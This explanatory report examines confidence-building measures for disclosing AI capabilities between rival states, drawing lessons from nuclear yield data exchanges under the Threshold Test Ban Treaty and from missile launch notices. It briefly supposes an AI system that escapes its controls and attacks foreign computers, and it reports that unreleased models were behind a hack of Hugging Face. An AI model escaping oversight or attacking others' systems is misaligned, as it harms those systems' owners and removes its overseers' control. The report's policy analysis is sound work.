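# Confidence-building measures for disclosing AI capabilities between rival states

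## What a confidence-building measure is and what an AI disclosure could contain

A confidence-building measure is a step that reduces states' uncertainty about each other's capabilities, activities or intentions without limiting what any of them may have. Governments have used such measures since the Cold War to lower the risk of a war that neither side wants. For example, a state may invite foreign observers to a military exercise, exchange figures on troop movements, or maintain a hotline to an adversary's capital. In recent years, researchers and governments have asked whether similar steps could work for artificial intelligence (AI), where rival powers have to guess what each other's systems can do. Most of the ideas under discussion involve briefings in which rivals describe their systems' abilities to each other, tests that they run together or entrust to a third party, or advance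 notice of the very large computations used to train new AI models.

### Reducing uncertainty and setting limits

Confidence-building measures took shape after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. Their Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulated dangerous manoeuvres by warships and provided for regular consultation. In 1975 a conference of European and North American states in Helsinki gave the concept formal standing. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre recount this history in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They write that both superpowers accepted that war might come but wanted to be sure it would start only if someone had decided on it.

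States that sign an arms control agreement promise to limit or give up developing, building, fielding or using certain weapons. States that take part in a confidence-building measure keep their weapons but share some information about them with other states.

Some writers also count restrictions as confidence-building measures. Horowitz and Scharre borrow a list from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins that covers information-sharing, inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on military readiness and operations. These limits are restrictions, although they apply to what forces do and not to what a state owns. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, also include restrictions, dividing the measures into "additive" ones, which add a new practice, and "restrictive" ones. A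 narrower definition that excludes restrictions is more useful for AI disclosure, because a government that would reject any cap on its AI might still agree to describe it.

Such measures are also easy to start because they can involve few parties, are usually voluntary, and in the United States need no approval from Congress. They are just as easy to abandon, and a state can suspend one to protest against a rival's behaviour. Their record is mixed. The United States and China signed agreements in 1998 and 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued. Measures on the border between China and India did not prevent the fighting of 2020, though Horowitz and Scharre think they probably kept the death toll down, since both sides mostly avoided firearms.

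### Models, training runs and evaluations

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, of which there can be trillions. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process huge quantities of text, code and other data and gradually adjust the parameters until the model predicts the data well. Later stages of training reward the model for completing tasks or for answering the way its developer wants. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so a model can lose that status within months as more capable ones appear.

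The usual measure of a training run is the number of FLOP it uses. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP; 100,000 such chips, running without pause, would need about twelve days. Computing on that scale takes large buildings and a great deal of electricity, which is partly why FLOP appeals to anyone who wants warning of a rival's next model. But the figure measures only the computation that went into a model, and a developer with better methods can get a stronger model from the same amount.

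Developers need to test a model's outputs. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, and it may consist of multiple-choice questions, puzzles, simulations or controlled comparisons. Developers also use red teaming, in which people approach the model as a malicious user would, to find out what it could help such a user do. Shoker and colleagues warn that both methods give only a partial view, since no team has time to ask a large model every possible question. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

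Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that developers often discover a model's new abilities only by testing it after training. This makes AI an odd subject for disclosure. The designer of a missile, by contrast, knows roughly how far it should fly before anyone launches it.

### What a rival can see

Seismometers in other countries can record an underground nuclear explosion, and in a 1974 treaty the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data that would help each interpret the other's tests. A finished AI model, by contrast, is a set of files that its owner can use for months without producing any signal that would let a foreign government measure its capabilities.

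Horowitz and Scharre argued in 2021 that as military capability moves into software, relative strength could become harder to judge, raising the risk of miscalculation. They also allowed that AI might improve the collection and analysis of intelligence enough to make military power easier to judge. Those improvements should help most with things that sensors can detect, such as ships, bases and data centres, and much less with the abilities of a model running inside a data centre.

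A rival can test any model a company sells to the public, but in 2026 public models became a poor guide to the best that American developers had. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in Axios that the two companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies, where some people want to keep future frontier models for internal use and others want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and some have a side in that debate, but neither company disputed in its reply that the stronger models exist. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

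Anthropic had already confirmed part of this. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's August risk report described an internal model that appeared to be stronger than its best existing model, Mythos 5. Staff used both heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release the new one. The improvement was smaller than the jump to Mythos earlier in the year, and Anthropic explained that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell. A stronger internal model may therefore be an experiment that turned out well rather than a major secret advance.

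Partial release also makes a model's capabilities harder for outsiders to judge. In April, Anthropic limited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to a little over 40 organisations because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). It expected other companies to release comparable models within six to 18 months. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to reserve the strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers at first. A foreign analyst who tested the public version of Astra would have missed the abilities that matter most to a security service, despite testing the right model.

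Rough estimates of the gap exist for one company, Anthropic. Brinton, in the November 2026 forum post *If it's not safe for the public*, used a chart of the company's models to estimate that the gap between internal and public versions averaged about 5 points on its capability index from late February to late September. The chart dates an internal model from the day most employees could use it, so counting from when the first few researchers had access would give a larger gap. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he reasons that when progress speeds up, the same delay in months hides a larger difference in ability. Preparing a model for the public also requires safeguards, legal work and secure hosting, which divert effort from building the next model. Patel uses the forecast to argue for a rule that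 would force companies to release a model before they use it to develop a successor, but the forecast doesn't depend on whether the rule is a good idea.

Hidden models occasionally produce something that outsiders can check. Mills noted that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. This is about as close as AI has come to a public test explosion. Anyone with the training can examine the proof and conclude that the model is at least that good at mathematics. But the proof does not show how much better the model might be, and it reveals very little about what the model could do to a power grid.

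Access granted by the developer helps outside evaluators, but their estimates can still be very uncertain. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff saw internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, though they did not have unrestricted access. They estimated that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

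In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other AI developers. Such redactions are meant to keep details from readers such as a rival state, and a government briefing one would face the same choice about the same details. People who see the evidence may also disagree about what it means. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's judgement that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

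The developer may also be unsure what its model can do, which limits how accurate any briefing can be. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that it was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability, as Axios noted.

### Three kinds of disclosure

The three measures deal with different parts of this problem. The table shows what a typical version of each could contain, though none has a standard format.

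| Measure | What it reveals | To whom | When | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability briefing | A state's own account of what its AI systems can do, perhaps with test results or word of internal models | Officials of the rival state | At agreed intervals, or around a major advance | Whether the account is true and complete; how developers built the systems |
| Shared or third-party evaluation | How a particular model performs on agreed tests | Joint testers, or a third party that passes on results | Once a model is ready to test | Abilities that the tests miss; models that nobody submits |
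| Training-run notice | That a large computation is coming, with its size and dates | The rival government, or a common register | Before the run begins | What the finished model will be able to do; gains that need no large run |

A briefing can cover the most ground, but it also requires the most trust. A government could describe an internal model that no outsider has used, and the listener would have only its word. That government may be tempted to exaggerate its capabilities to deter a rival, or to understate them to avoid provoking a race. Shared tests make such bluffing harder, but they cover only the models and skills that somebody chose to test. Shoker and colleagues note that test results can show what a model does while revealing little about how its developer made it, an advantage that also bears on briefings.

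A training-run notice is useful because it makes the run less of a surprise. A rival that expects a large run in March has less reason to interpret frantic activity at a data centre that month as preparation for something worse. The notice contains no claim about capability, since nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

Incident warnings are a separate category. A state sends one when something has gone wrong, for example when an AI system has escaped its controls and is attacking foreign computers, so that the other side does not mistake an accident for an attack. The channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is for these warnings. A warning need not describe the system's general capabilities, and a state could send one without ever having held a briefing or announced a training run.

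In practice, incident reports may reveal some information about capabilities. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An honest account of such an event would give a rival some information about what internal models can do. Shoker and colleagues met the same difficulty in 2023, when participants at their workshop could not agree on which model behaviours should count as incidents. They suggested that the discovery of a dangerous new ability might need different treatment from large-scale misuse of a model.

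### How the idea reached AI policy

Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 list of confidence-building measures addressed military AI. They worried that drones might misread a tense encounter at sea, or that commanders might rush untested systems into service for fear that the enemy would do so first. The list, which they offered for discussion rather than as a programme, includes talks between armed forces and between academics, a code of conduct, rules for autonomous vehicles in contested areas modelled on the 1972 agreement, markings showing how autonomous a vehicle is, and a commitment to human control over nuclear launches.

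The paper's closest proposal to disclosure is that states publish how they test military AI, without revealing what the systems can do. The paper explains that even this has a drawback, because a rival that learns to test better will have weapons that are more effective as well as less prone to accidents. A government has to decide whether it fears the accidents or the more effective weapons more. The paper is dated in places. It says that the most advanced AI could not understand the kind of broad guidance a commander gives, and it hardly mentions general-purpose models that companies built for the public.

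Two years later, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on those models. Participants came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft. Shoker and colleagues record the participants' proposals: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards (documents in which a developer sets out a model's uses, limits and test results), watermarks for AI-generated content, joint red teaming and table-top exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations.

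System cards are a forerunner of the capability briefing, but the participants identified problems with them. A card often describes an early version of a model that outsiders cannot use, so they cannot repeat the tests, and a hostile state might have several reasons to overstate or understate the results. The proposed remedy was to supplement the cards with joint red teaming. This is also difficult, partly because US arms-export rules restrict sharing some weapons-related information with foreigners. Many laboratories therefore limited red teaming to information that the rules do not control.

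Neither list includes advance notice of training runs or addresses the situation of 2026, in which companies internally use models well ahead of any they sell. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the only language model whose system card the workshop paper cites, and the participants worried about the gap between a raw model and the safer version that the public could use.

The participants warned that diplomats would struggle to give assurances to a foreign counterpart if they did not know what capabilities existed inside their own borders, a difficulty that has since grown. The participants were also unsure what would persuade states to take part. One suggestion was to reward states that accept monitoring with access to testing facilities and pools of data, but the United States and China already have plenty of data.

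## Nuclear yield data under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other the yield, or energy released, of some of their nuclear explosions. Each could already record the other's underground tests on distant seismometers, but neither could calculate accurate yields from those recordings without data that only the testing country had. The two countries did not exchange that data for fourteen years. During that time the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding an agreed yield limit, largely because American officials corrected too little for the rock under the Soviet test site.

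### The limit and the data each side owed

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It prohibited underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT), roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit came from bargaining inside the US government, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these three limits.

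The limit took effect only at the end of March 1976. In the meantime, the United States tested new warheads at two to seven times the limit and assumed the Soviet Union was doing the same. Slight cheating afterwards would therefore have gained either country little, since each presumably already had the test results it needed for its next generation of missiles.

A cap on yields is arms control. The exchange of data attached to it was closer to a confidence-building measure, because the figures themselves restricted nobody. Under the protocol signed with the treaty (1974), each side had to hand over:

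- the boundaries of its test sites, and of each geologically distinct area within them;
- the geology of those areas, including the density and porosity of the rock, its water content, the depth of the water table and the speed at which seismic waves travel through it;
- the coordinates of each weapon test, after the explosion;
- the yield, date, time, depth and coordinates of two tests in each distinct area, for calibration.

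Calibration here means using explosions of known size to work out how large a signal the ground at a particular site produces. The two tests had to be as close as possible to 150 kilotons, and at least 15 kilotons. Neither side had to set off a new explosion for this purpose; figures from past tests would do. Van der Vink and Paine write that the protocol also obliged each side to announce its tests in advance, but the text requires each side to disclose only the location, and only after the test. The 1974 arrangement would have improved each side's knowledge of its rival's explosions but given it no advance notice of them.

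The two governments did not have to hand over the boundaries, geology and calibration figures until the day they exchanged instruments of ratification, the documents that formally bring a treaty into force. Each side would have a chance to study the other's data shortly before that day.

Ratification took sixteen years. President Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban on testing, and supporters of a ban feared that opponents would use the vote to attach conditions that would prevent it. The Senate took the treaty up again in the 1980s but did not complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions well enough. Yet the two governments were not due to exchange the data that would have improved those measurements until the treaty was ratified. They broke the deadlock only in June 1988, when they exchanged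 yields under a separate arrangement, more than two years before the treaty came into force.

### From magnitude to kilotons

Seismic stations all over the world readily detect an explosion of 150 kilotons. Working out its size takes two steps. Seismologists first measure the P waves, compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth and usually reach a station first. They take the logarithm of the wave's height divided by its period, correct for distance, and average the results from many stations to get a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula of this form:

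m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that seismologists find by fitting a line to explosions of known yield. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara. The official constants were secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, gave the line log Y = 1.25m − 4.95 for large explosions in Nevada. Rearranged, this gives a = 3.96 and b = 0.8.

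The Nevada line overestimates yields at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, so the same explosion there sends out a stronger signal. American seismologists had seen the effect at home with Longshot, an 80-kiloton device that the United States exploded under an Alaskan island in 1965. The Nevada line gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

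Because the formula is logarithmic, a small offset in magnitude causes a large error in yield. If the ground adds d to the magnitude, the formula overstates the yield by a factor of 10^(d/b). An offset of 0.35 multiplies the estimate by about 2.7 if b is 0.8, and by about 2.9 if b is 0.75. The table applies Evernden and Marsh's line to a magnitude of 6.2, which the largest Soviet tests reached in the late 1970s.

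| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kilotons |
| 0.20, the US government's choice in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's value for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |

The same recording can therefore indicate a gross violation or a test close to the limit, depending on one number that describes the rock.

In 1977 the scientific panel of the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests agreed unanimously that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. Evernden and Marsh complain that officials never explained the low figure. Van der Vink and Paine say the panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet explosion. This caution reduced the risk of missing a violation, but it also made tests near the limit look like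 violations, and the error recurred in every estimate.

Rayleigh waves, a second kind of seismic wave, provided a check on the P-wave estimates. They travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada, so one formula works for hard rock almost anywhere. Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions from both kinds of wave. Without a correction, the P-wave estimates were three to four times higher than the Rayleigh-wave estimates. The two sets agreed after Evernden and Marsh corrected the P-wave magnitudes by 0.35 for the Soviet Union's Arctic test site and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

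### The accusations

The Air Force centre began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect in 1976. Carter's officials protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. By 1980 the accusation was public. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* put the yield of a test on 14 September that year at 320 to 640 kilotons and called it a violation. President Ronald Reagan made the charge official in a January 1984 message to Congress, finding the Soviet Union "likely to have violated" the limit (Reagan Library, 1984). His administration repeated the finding in later reports.

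The accusers had an argument that did not depend on the correction for the rock. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) dismissed any figure for that correction as an educated guess, but pointed out that analysts can compare explosions at the same Soviet site with each other because the waves pass through the same rock. Most of the suspicious tests took place in one area of the Semipalatinsk site, where the largest magnitudes rose from about 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976. On Evernden and Marsh's line, a rise of 0.4 means that yields roughly tripled. If the Soviet Union had already been testing at 150 kilotons in 1976, its largest later tests would have been close to 475 kilotons.

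The weak point is the assumption about 1976. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, noted that the pattern of tests at the site had been similar in the two years before the treaty. It also reported a suggestion that the Soviet Union had moved its larger explosions from the Arctic to Kazakhstan. Either could mean that the early tests were small. With a correction of 0.45, a magnitude of 5.8 corresponds to about 55 kilotons.

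Officials and scientists also disagreed about how to interpret the error in the estimates. Officials put the uncertainty at a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, who led the US side in the talks on testing, told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that no planner could count on an estimate that low. A 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and is just as likely to be measured at 600 or more. If a country cheated repeatedly, its chance of being detected would grow with each test.

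That reply applies only to random error. A country that knew its rival consistently underestimated the yields of its explosions could exploit the error every time. The United States overestimated Soviet yields, so its error created false alarms and gave the Soviet Union nothing to exploit.

Random error also shrinks when analysts combine independent methods. Three methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two give a combined uncertainty factor of about 1.5. For explosions in Nevada, American researchers reduced the uncertainty factor from 1.45 with P waves alone to 1.33 by adding two other seismic measures. Averaging cannot remove an error that affects every measurement in the same way, which is why the treaty's calibration tests were important.

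### What later analysis found

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet Union had observed a yield limit and that the evidence was consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had a best estimate above 150 kilotons, but so did roughly the same number of American tests when analysts applied the same method to them. Measurement error should produce some estimates above the limit, because about half of the tests a country conducts at exactly 150 kilotons will appear slightly larger. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

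The agency printed estimates by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, the estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. The estimate for the September 1980 test was 150 kilotons, while the magazine had put it at 320 to 640.

Evernden and Marsh also thought the Soviet Union had complied, but their yield estimates were higher. Even with a correction of 0.45, they found that the largest tests at Semipalatinsk averaged about 175 kilotons. They suggested that the formula might be slightly off or the correction still too small, among other explanations, and did not rule out that five tests had somewhat exceeded the limit. Sykes and colleagues used a smaller correction but reached a figure some 20 kilotons lower, so the two groups must have used different magnitudes, different constants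 or both.

These sources are also less independent than they look. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment study whose findings he later defended. Sykes sat on its advisory panel, and Evernden took part in several of its workshops. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was pressing to end testing. The most useful support comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no such interest. It did some of the first statistical studies of Soviet yields, and the head of its treaty verification programme told the Senate in 1987 that these studies suggested compliance.

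In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. A seismic station in Norway had recorded four of them clearly enough for comparison, based on a type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust. Van der Vink and Paine plotted the published yields against the Norwegian measurements, and all four fell within 30 per cent of a common line. The sample was small, and the comparison could not have detected a uniform lie, because halving every published yield would have moved the line without scattering the points. By 1992 seismologists had used the published Soviet yields, along with announced yields from other explosions, to fit a line relating magnitude (m) to yield in kilotons (Y) for part of the Semipalatinsk site: m = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y. By this formula, a magnitude of 6.2 corresponds to about 150 kilotons.

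The US government only partly withdrew its accusation. In June 1988, when asked to explain the finding of likely violations, the director of the arms control agency said the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He treated uncertainty about the Soviet tests as evidence of violations. In February 1990, the administration of George H. W. Bush dropped the word "likely" and told Congress that past evidence had suggested some tests were over the limit.

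Van der Vink and Paine believe that the dispute was really about whether to keep testing nuclear weapons. In their view, officials who wanted to continue exaggerated the seismological uncertainty to prevent a move to a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some people in government welcomed time-consuming work on verification for that reason. The US government had also turned down chances to get better data. In 1979 it proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, then backed out after the Soviet side accepted, citing export controls imposed over the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1987 the White House rejected a plan from members of Congress for twelve stations on Soviet territory, while criticising seismologists for having no data from there.

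However, *Arms-Test Curbs Set Off a Dispute* (Gordon, 1986) reported that the CIA and the Energy Department had criticized the administration's monitoring plan.

Private scientists were the first to gain access. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. A group of American universities used this agreement to negotiate a larger network, which the US Geological Survey joined in 1988.

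### The two explosions of 1988

Reagan's officials wanted to replace distant seismometers with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the rate indicates the yield.

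The administration described CORRTEX as a direct measurement, accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons. But like seismology, it infers yield from the movement of rock. At the bottom of a 700-metre hole, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable shifts an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50. The estimate also depends on which milliseconds of data analysts use. Data from a 62-kiloton American explosion gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons over one interval and 60 over a narrower one. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that seismology could match CORRTEX's accuracy once the Soviet site was calibrated. CORRTEX also cannot detect a secret test, since the testing country has to let the other side drill beforehand.

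A cable beside a single explosion could, however, fill a gap in the 1974 protocol, which contained no way to check the calibration yields. If a country declared a 200-kiloton explosion as 100 kilotons, its rival would halve every later estimate, and a 300-kiloton test would appear to comply. For this reason, many experts doubted that the protocol's data would be worth much. The cable would give the rival a yield that did not depend on the tester's word, and the rival could then use seismometers to monitor the other tests.

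At their Washington summit in December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to try both methods in a Joint Verification Experiment. Each country would explode one bomb at its own site while the other's scientists measured the explosion. The Soviet side required that the equipment not reveal how the bomb was built. The agreement setting out the rules ran to 105 pages.

The two sides exchanged data on 28 June 1988, before either explosion. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set—and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that each side provided the yields, locations and geology of five tests from the previous decade, along with rock cores from its testing areas. Troy Wade, who ran the US nuclear weapons programme at the Energy Department, told the newspaper that Americans had never seen Soviet yields before. By then 45 Soviet technicians were working in the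 Nevada desert. Americans could enter their camp only by invitation, and signs along the fenced cables warned that guards could use deadly force. In Kazakhstan, Soviet inspectors searched three Americans' crates and found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock from the test site.

The first bomb, named Kearsarge, exploded in Nevada on 17 August 1988. In a statement that day, held by the Reagan Library (1988), Reagan said he hoped the experiment would persuade the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX. The Washington Post reported CORRTEX readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. But the Soviet news agency TASS announced that Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. The Americans had called seismic measurement unreliable. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty.

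The readings fell within CORRTEX's stated margin of error, so they did not discredit the technique. They did undercut the administration's reasoning. If American officials had treated a best estimate of 155 kilotons for their own test as they treated estimates for Soviet tests, they would have had to accuse the United States of a likely violation.

The second explosion followed near Semipalatinsk in September. The experiment gave the Americans real Soviet yields and a chance to measure a Soviet explosion on site, which let them correct their estimates of past and future tests. Soviet scientists received the same kind of data about Nevada and saw how CORRTEX worked, including how much its readings could vary. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the experiment also gave people from the two countries' weapons laboratories their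 first opportunity to work together.

The public learned much less than the two governments did. The US government refused to release the yield of the Soviet explosion or of the five earlier Soviet tests. In a sworn statement, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council quoted a Soviet deputy foreign minister as saying that the Soviets had suggested publishing the results of the joint experiment and the Americans had declined. The council sued for the data, and a court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved. The two governments had reduced their uncertainty about each other, but outside scientists still could not check either government's conclusions.

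### The protocol of 1990

A new protocol replaced the 1974 one in 1990 and set two main thresholds based on a test's planned yield. Above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the explosion with a cable near the bomb or with seismometers at agreed stations inside the testing country. Above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the site and take rock samples. Each side therefore had to give advance notice of its larger tests. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it came into force on 11 December 1990.

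By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, on 24 October, so no Soviet explosion was ever subject to the rights the United States had spent years demanding.

### How far the case carries over to AI

If the United States and China tied an exchange of AI test results to a wider agreement, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty tied the exchange of yield data to ratification, a dispute over that agreement could delay the results that might help settle it. The 1988 exchange went ahead because the United States and the Soviet Union separated it from ratification and started with a handful of past tests. An AI exchange might begin with models that newer ones have already replaced, since their owners would have less to lose by describing them.

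Intelligence agencies could also repeat the error of 1977. An analyst who is unsure how strong a rival's AI is may guess high, because missing a breakthrough seems worse than imagining one. If every estimate errs high for this reason, the rival will consistently appear more advanced than it is. Data from the rival can correct this only if officials are willing to use it, and a government that wants to build faster may not want to learn that its competitor is weaker than it thought.

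The nuclear powers were able to let their rivals measure a bomb's yield while keeping its design secret, because yield reveals little about design. Sharing AI test results offers some of the same protection, although a test that requires close access to a model may reveal more.

AI differs most from nuclear testing in its physical evidence. A false Soviet yield had to be consistent with recordings that foreigners already held, but a false claim about an AI model may have no foreign recording to contradict it. Even for nuclear tests, this protection is weaker when explosions are small, especially if a country muffles them by setting them off in a large cavity. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a US official accused China of hiding a 2020 nuclear test in this way.

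The rock under the Kazakhstan test site also stayed the same, so once the Americans had calibrated the site, they could reinterpret years-old tests and expect the correction to hold for later ones. But AI developers change their training methods and replace their models within months, so a comparison that was accurate for one model may be inaccurate for its successor.

Above all, the two governments were trying to measure the same thing. Seismometers, cables and chemical analysis of the debris all produced a figure in kilotons, and the chemical analysis was accurate to about 10 per cent. The main technical dispute was over one constant in a formula, which a few explosions of known size could settle. AI capability has no such unit, and neither a FLOP count nor a test score can substitute for one. Two rivals would have to agree on what their figures should measure before they could argue about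 the accuracy of each other's figures.

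## Missile launch notices, flight-test data and biological research declarations

Rival states can announce missile launches to each other without agreeing on how to measure a missile, because a launch notice needs little more than a date, a launch area and an impact area. The United States and the Soviet Union began announcing all their long-range launches to each other in 1988, and Russia continued to do so after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The two countries also exchanged flight-test data, which showed how the missiles performed, but that exchange shrank in 2009 and has since ended. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations about their research since 1987, but the Soviet Union filed its declarations while secretly developing the weapons that the treaty bans.

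### The agreements of 1971 and 1988

The Accidents Measures Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971, required emergency warnings and advance notice of some planned missile launches. Each side had to warn the other immediately if a nuclear weapon was involved in an unexplained incident, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Launches in other directions or within a country's own territory needed no notice.

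The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 added a weaker kind of notice. Each side had to publish a warning before a dangerous activity on the high seas, such as a missile test. The warning had to identify the area that ships and aircraft should avoid, but not the danger itself.

In 1982 President Reagan proposed that each side announce every launch of an intercontinental missile from land or submarine. Soviet negotiators would consider the idea only as part of a full treaty on strategic arms, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study of launch notices for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026). The proposal stayed in the draft of that treaty for years, until the Americans suggested in May 1988 that it be signed separately. The Soviet side accepted on a Sunday and handed over a draft very similar to the American one, according to a White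 House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). The foreign ministers signed the agreement that Tuesday, 31 May, four weeks before the exchange of nuclear yields, which the two governments had also separated from a larger treaty.

The agreement is six short articles long. The text in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* requires each side to send the following at least 24 hours before a launch:

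- the planned date, which stays valid for four days, so that a short delay or a cancellation needs no further message;
- the launch area, which for a submarine can be as vague as one quarter of an ocean, or a named sea or bay;
- the coordinates of the area where the warheads will come down, drawn as large as the launching country likes.

The notice does not have to include the type of missile, what it carries or the purpose of the test, so it need not reveal whether the missile is new or has been in service for twenty years. For a submarine launch, the notice gives only a general area, which helps keep the submarine hidden.

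These messages go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in September 1987 and which are staffed by translators and technical experts. A group in Congress had proposed "crisis control centres" in 1983, but leaders still had the hotline for emergencies, and the centres came to handle mainly routine notices, including those under most other arms agreements between the two countries. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) also requires each country to give at least 14 days' notice, through the centres, of one large exercise a year involving heavy bombers.

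### What a notice does for a warning officer

In 1980 the Soviet Union test-launched four missiles from a submarine, and the American warning system calculated that one appeared to be heading for the United States. Officials held an emergency conference to assess the threat. *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China*, a Federation of American Scientists memo (Maloney, 2024), cites estimates that the system's operators would have about two minutes to decide whether an attack was real.

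A state that receives a launch notice can compare it with what its sensors detect. A launch that matches the announced time, launch area and target is probably the test. But the notice cannot prove that the missile is unarmed, and a country planning a surprise attack could announce a test as cover. Alberque and colleagues raise this worry about the agreement between India and Pakistan, which allows several launches in one window.

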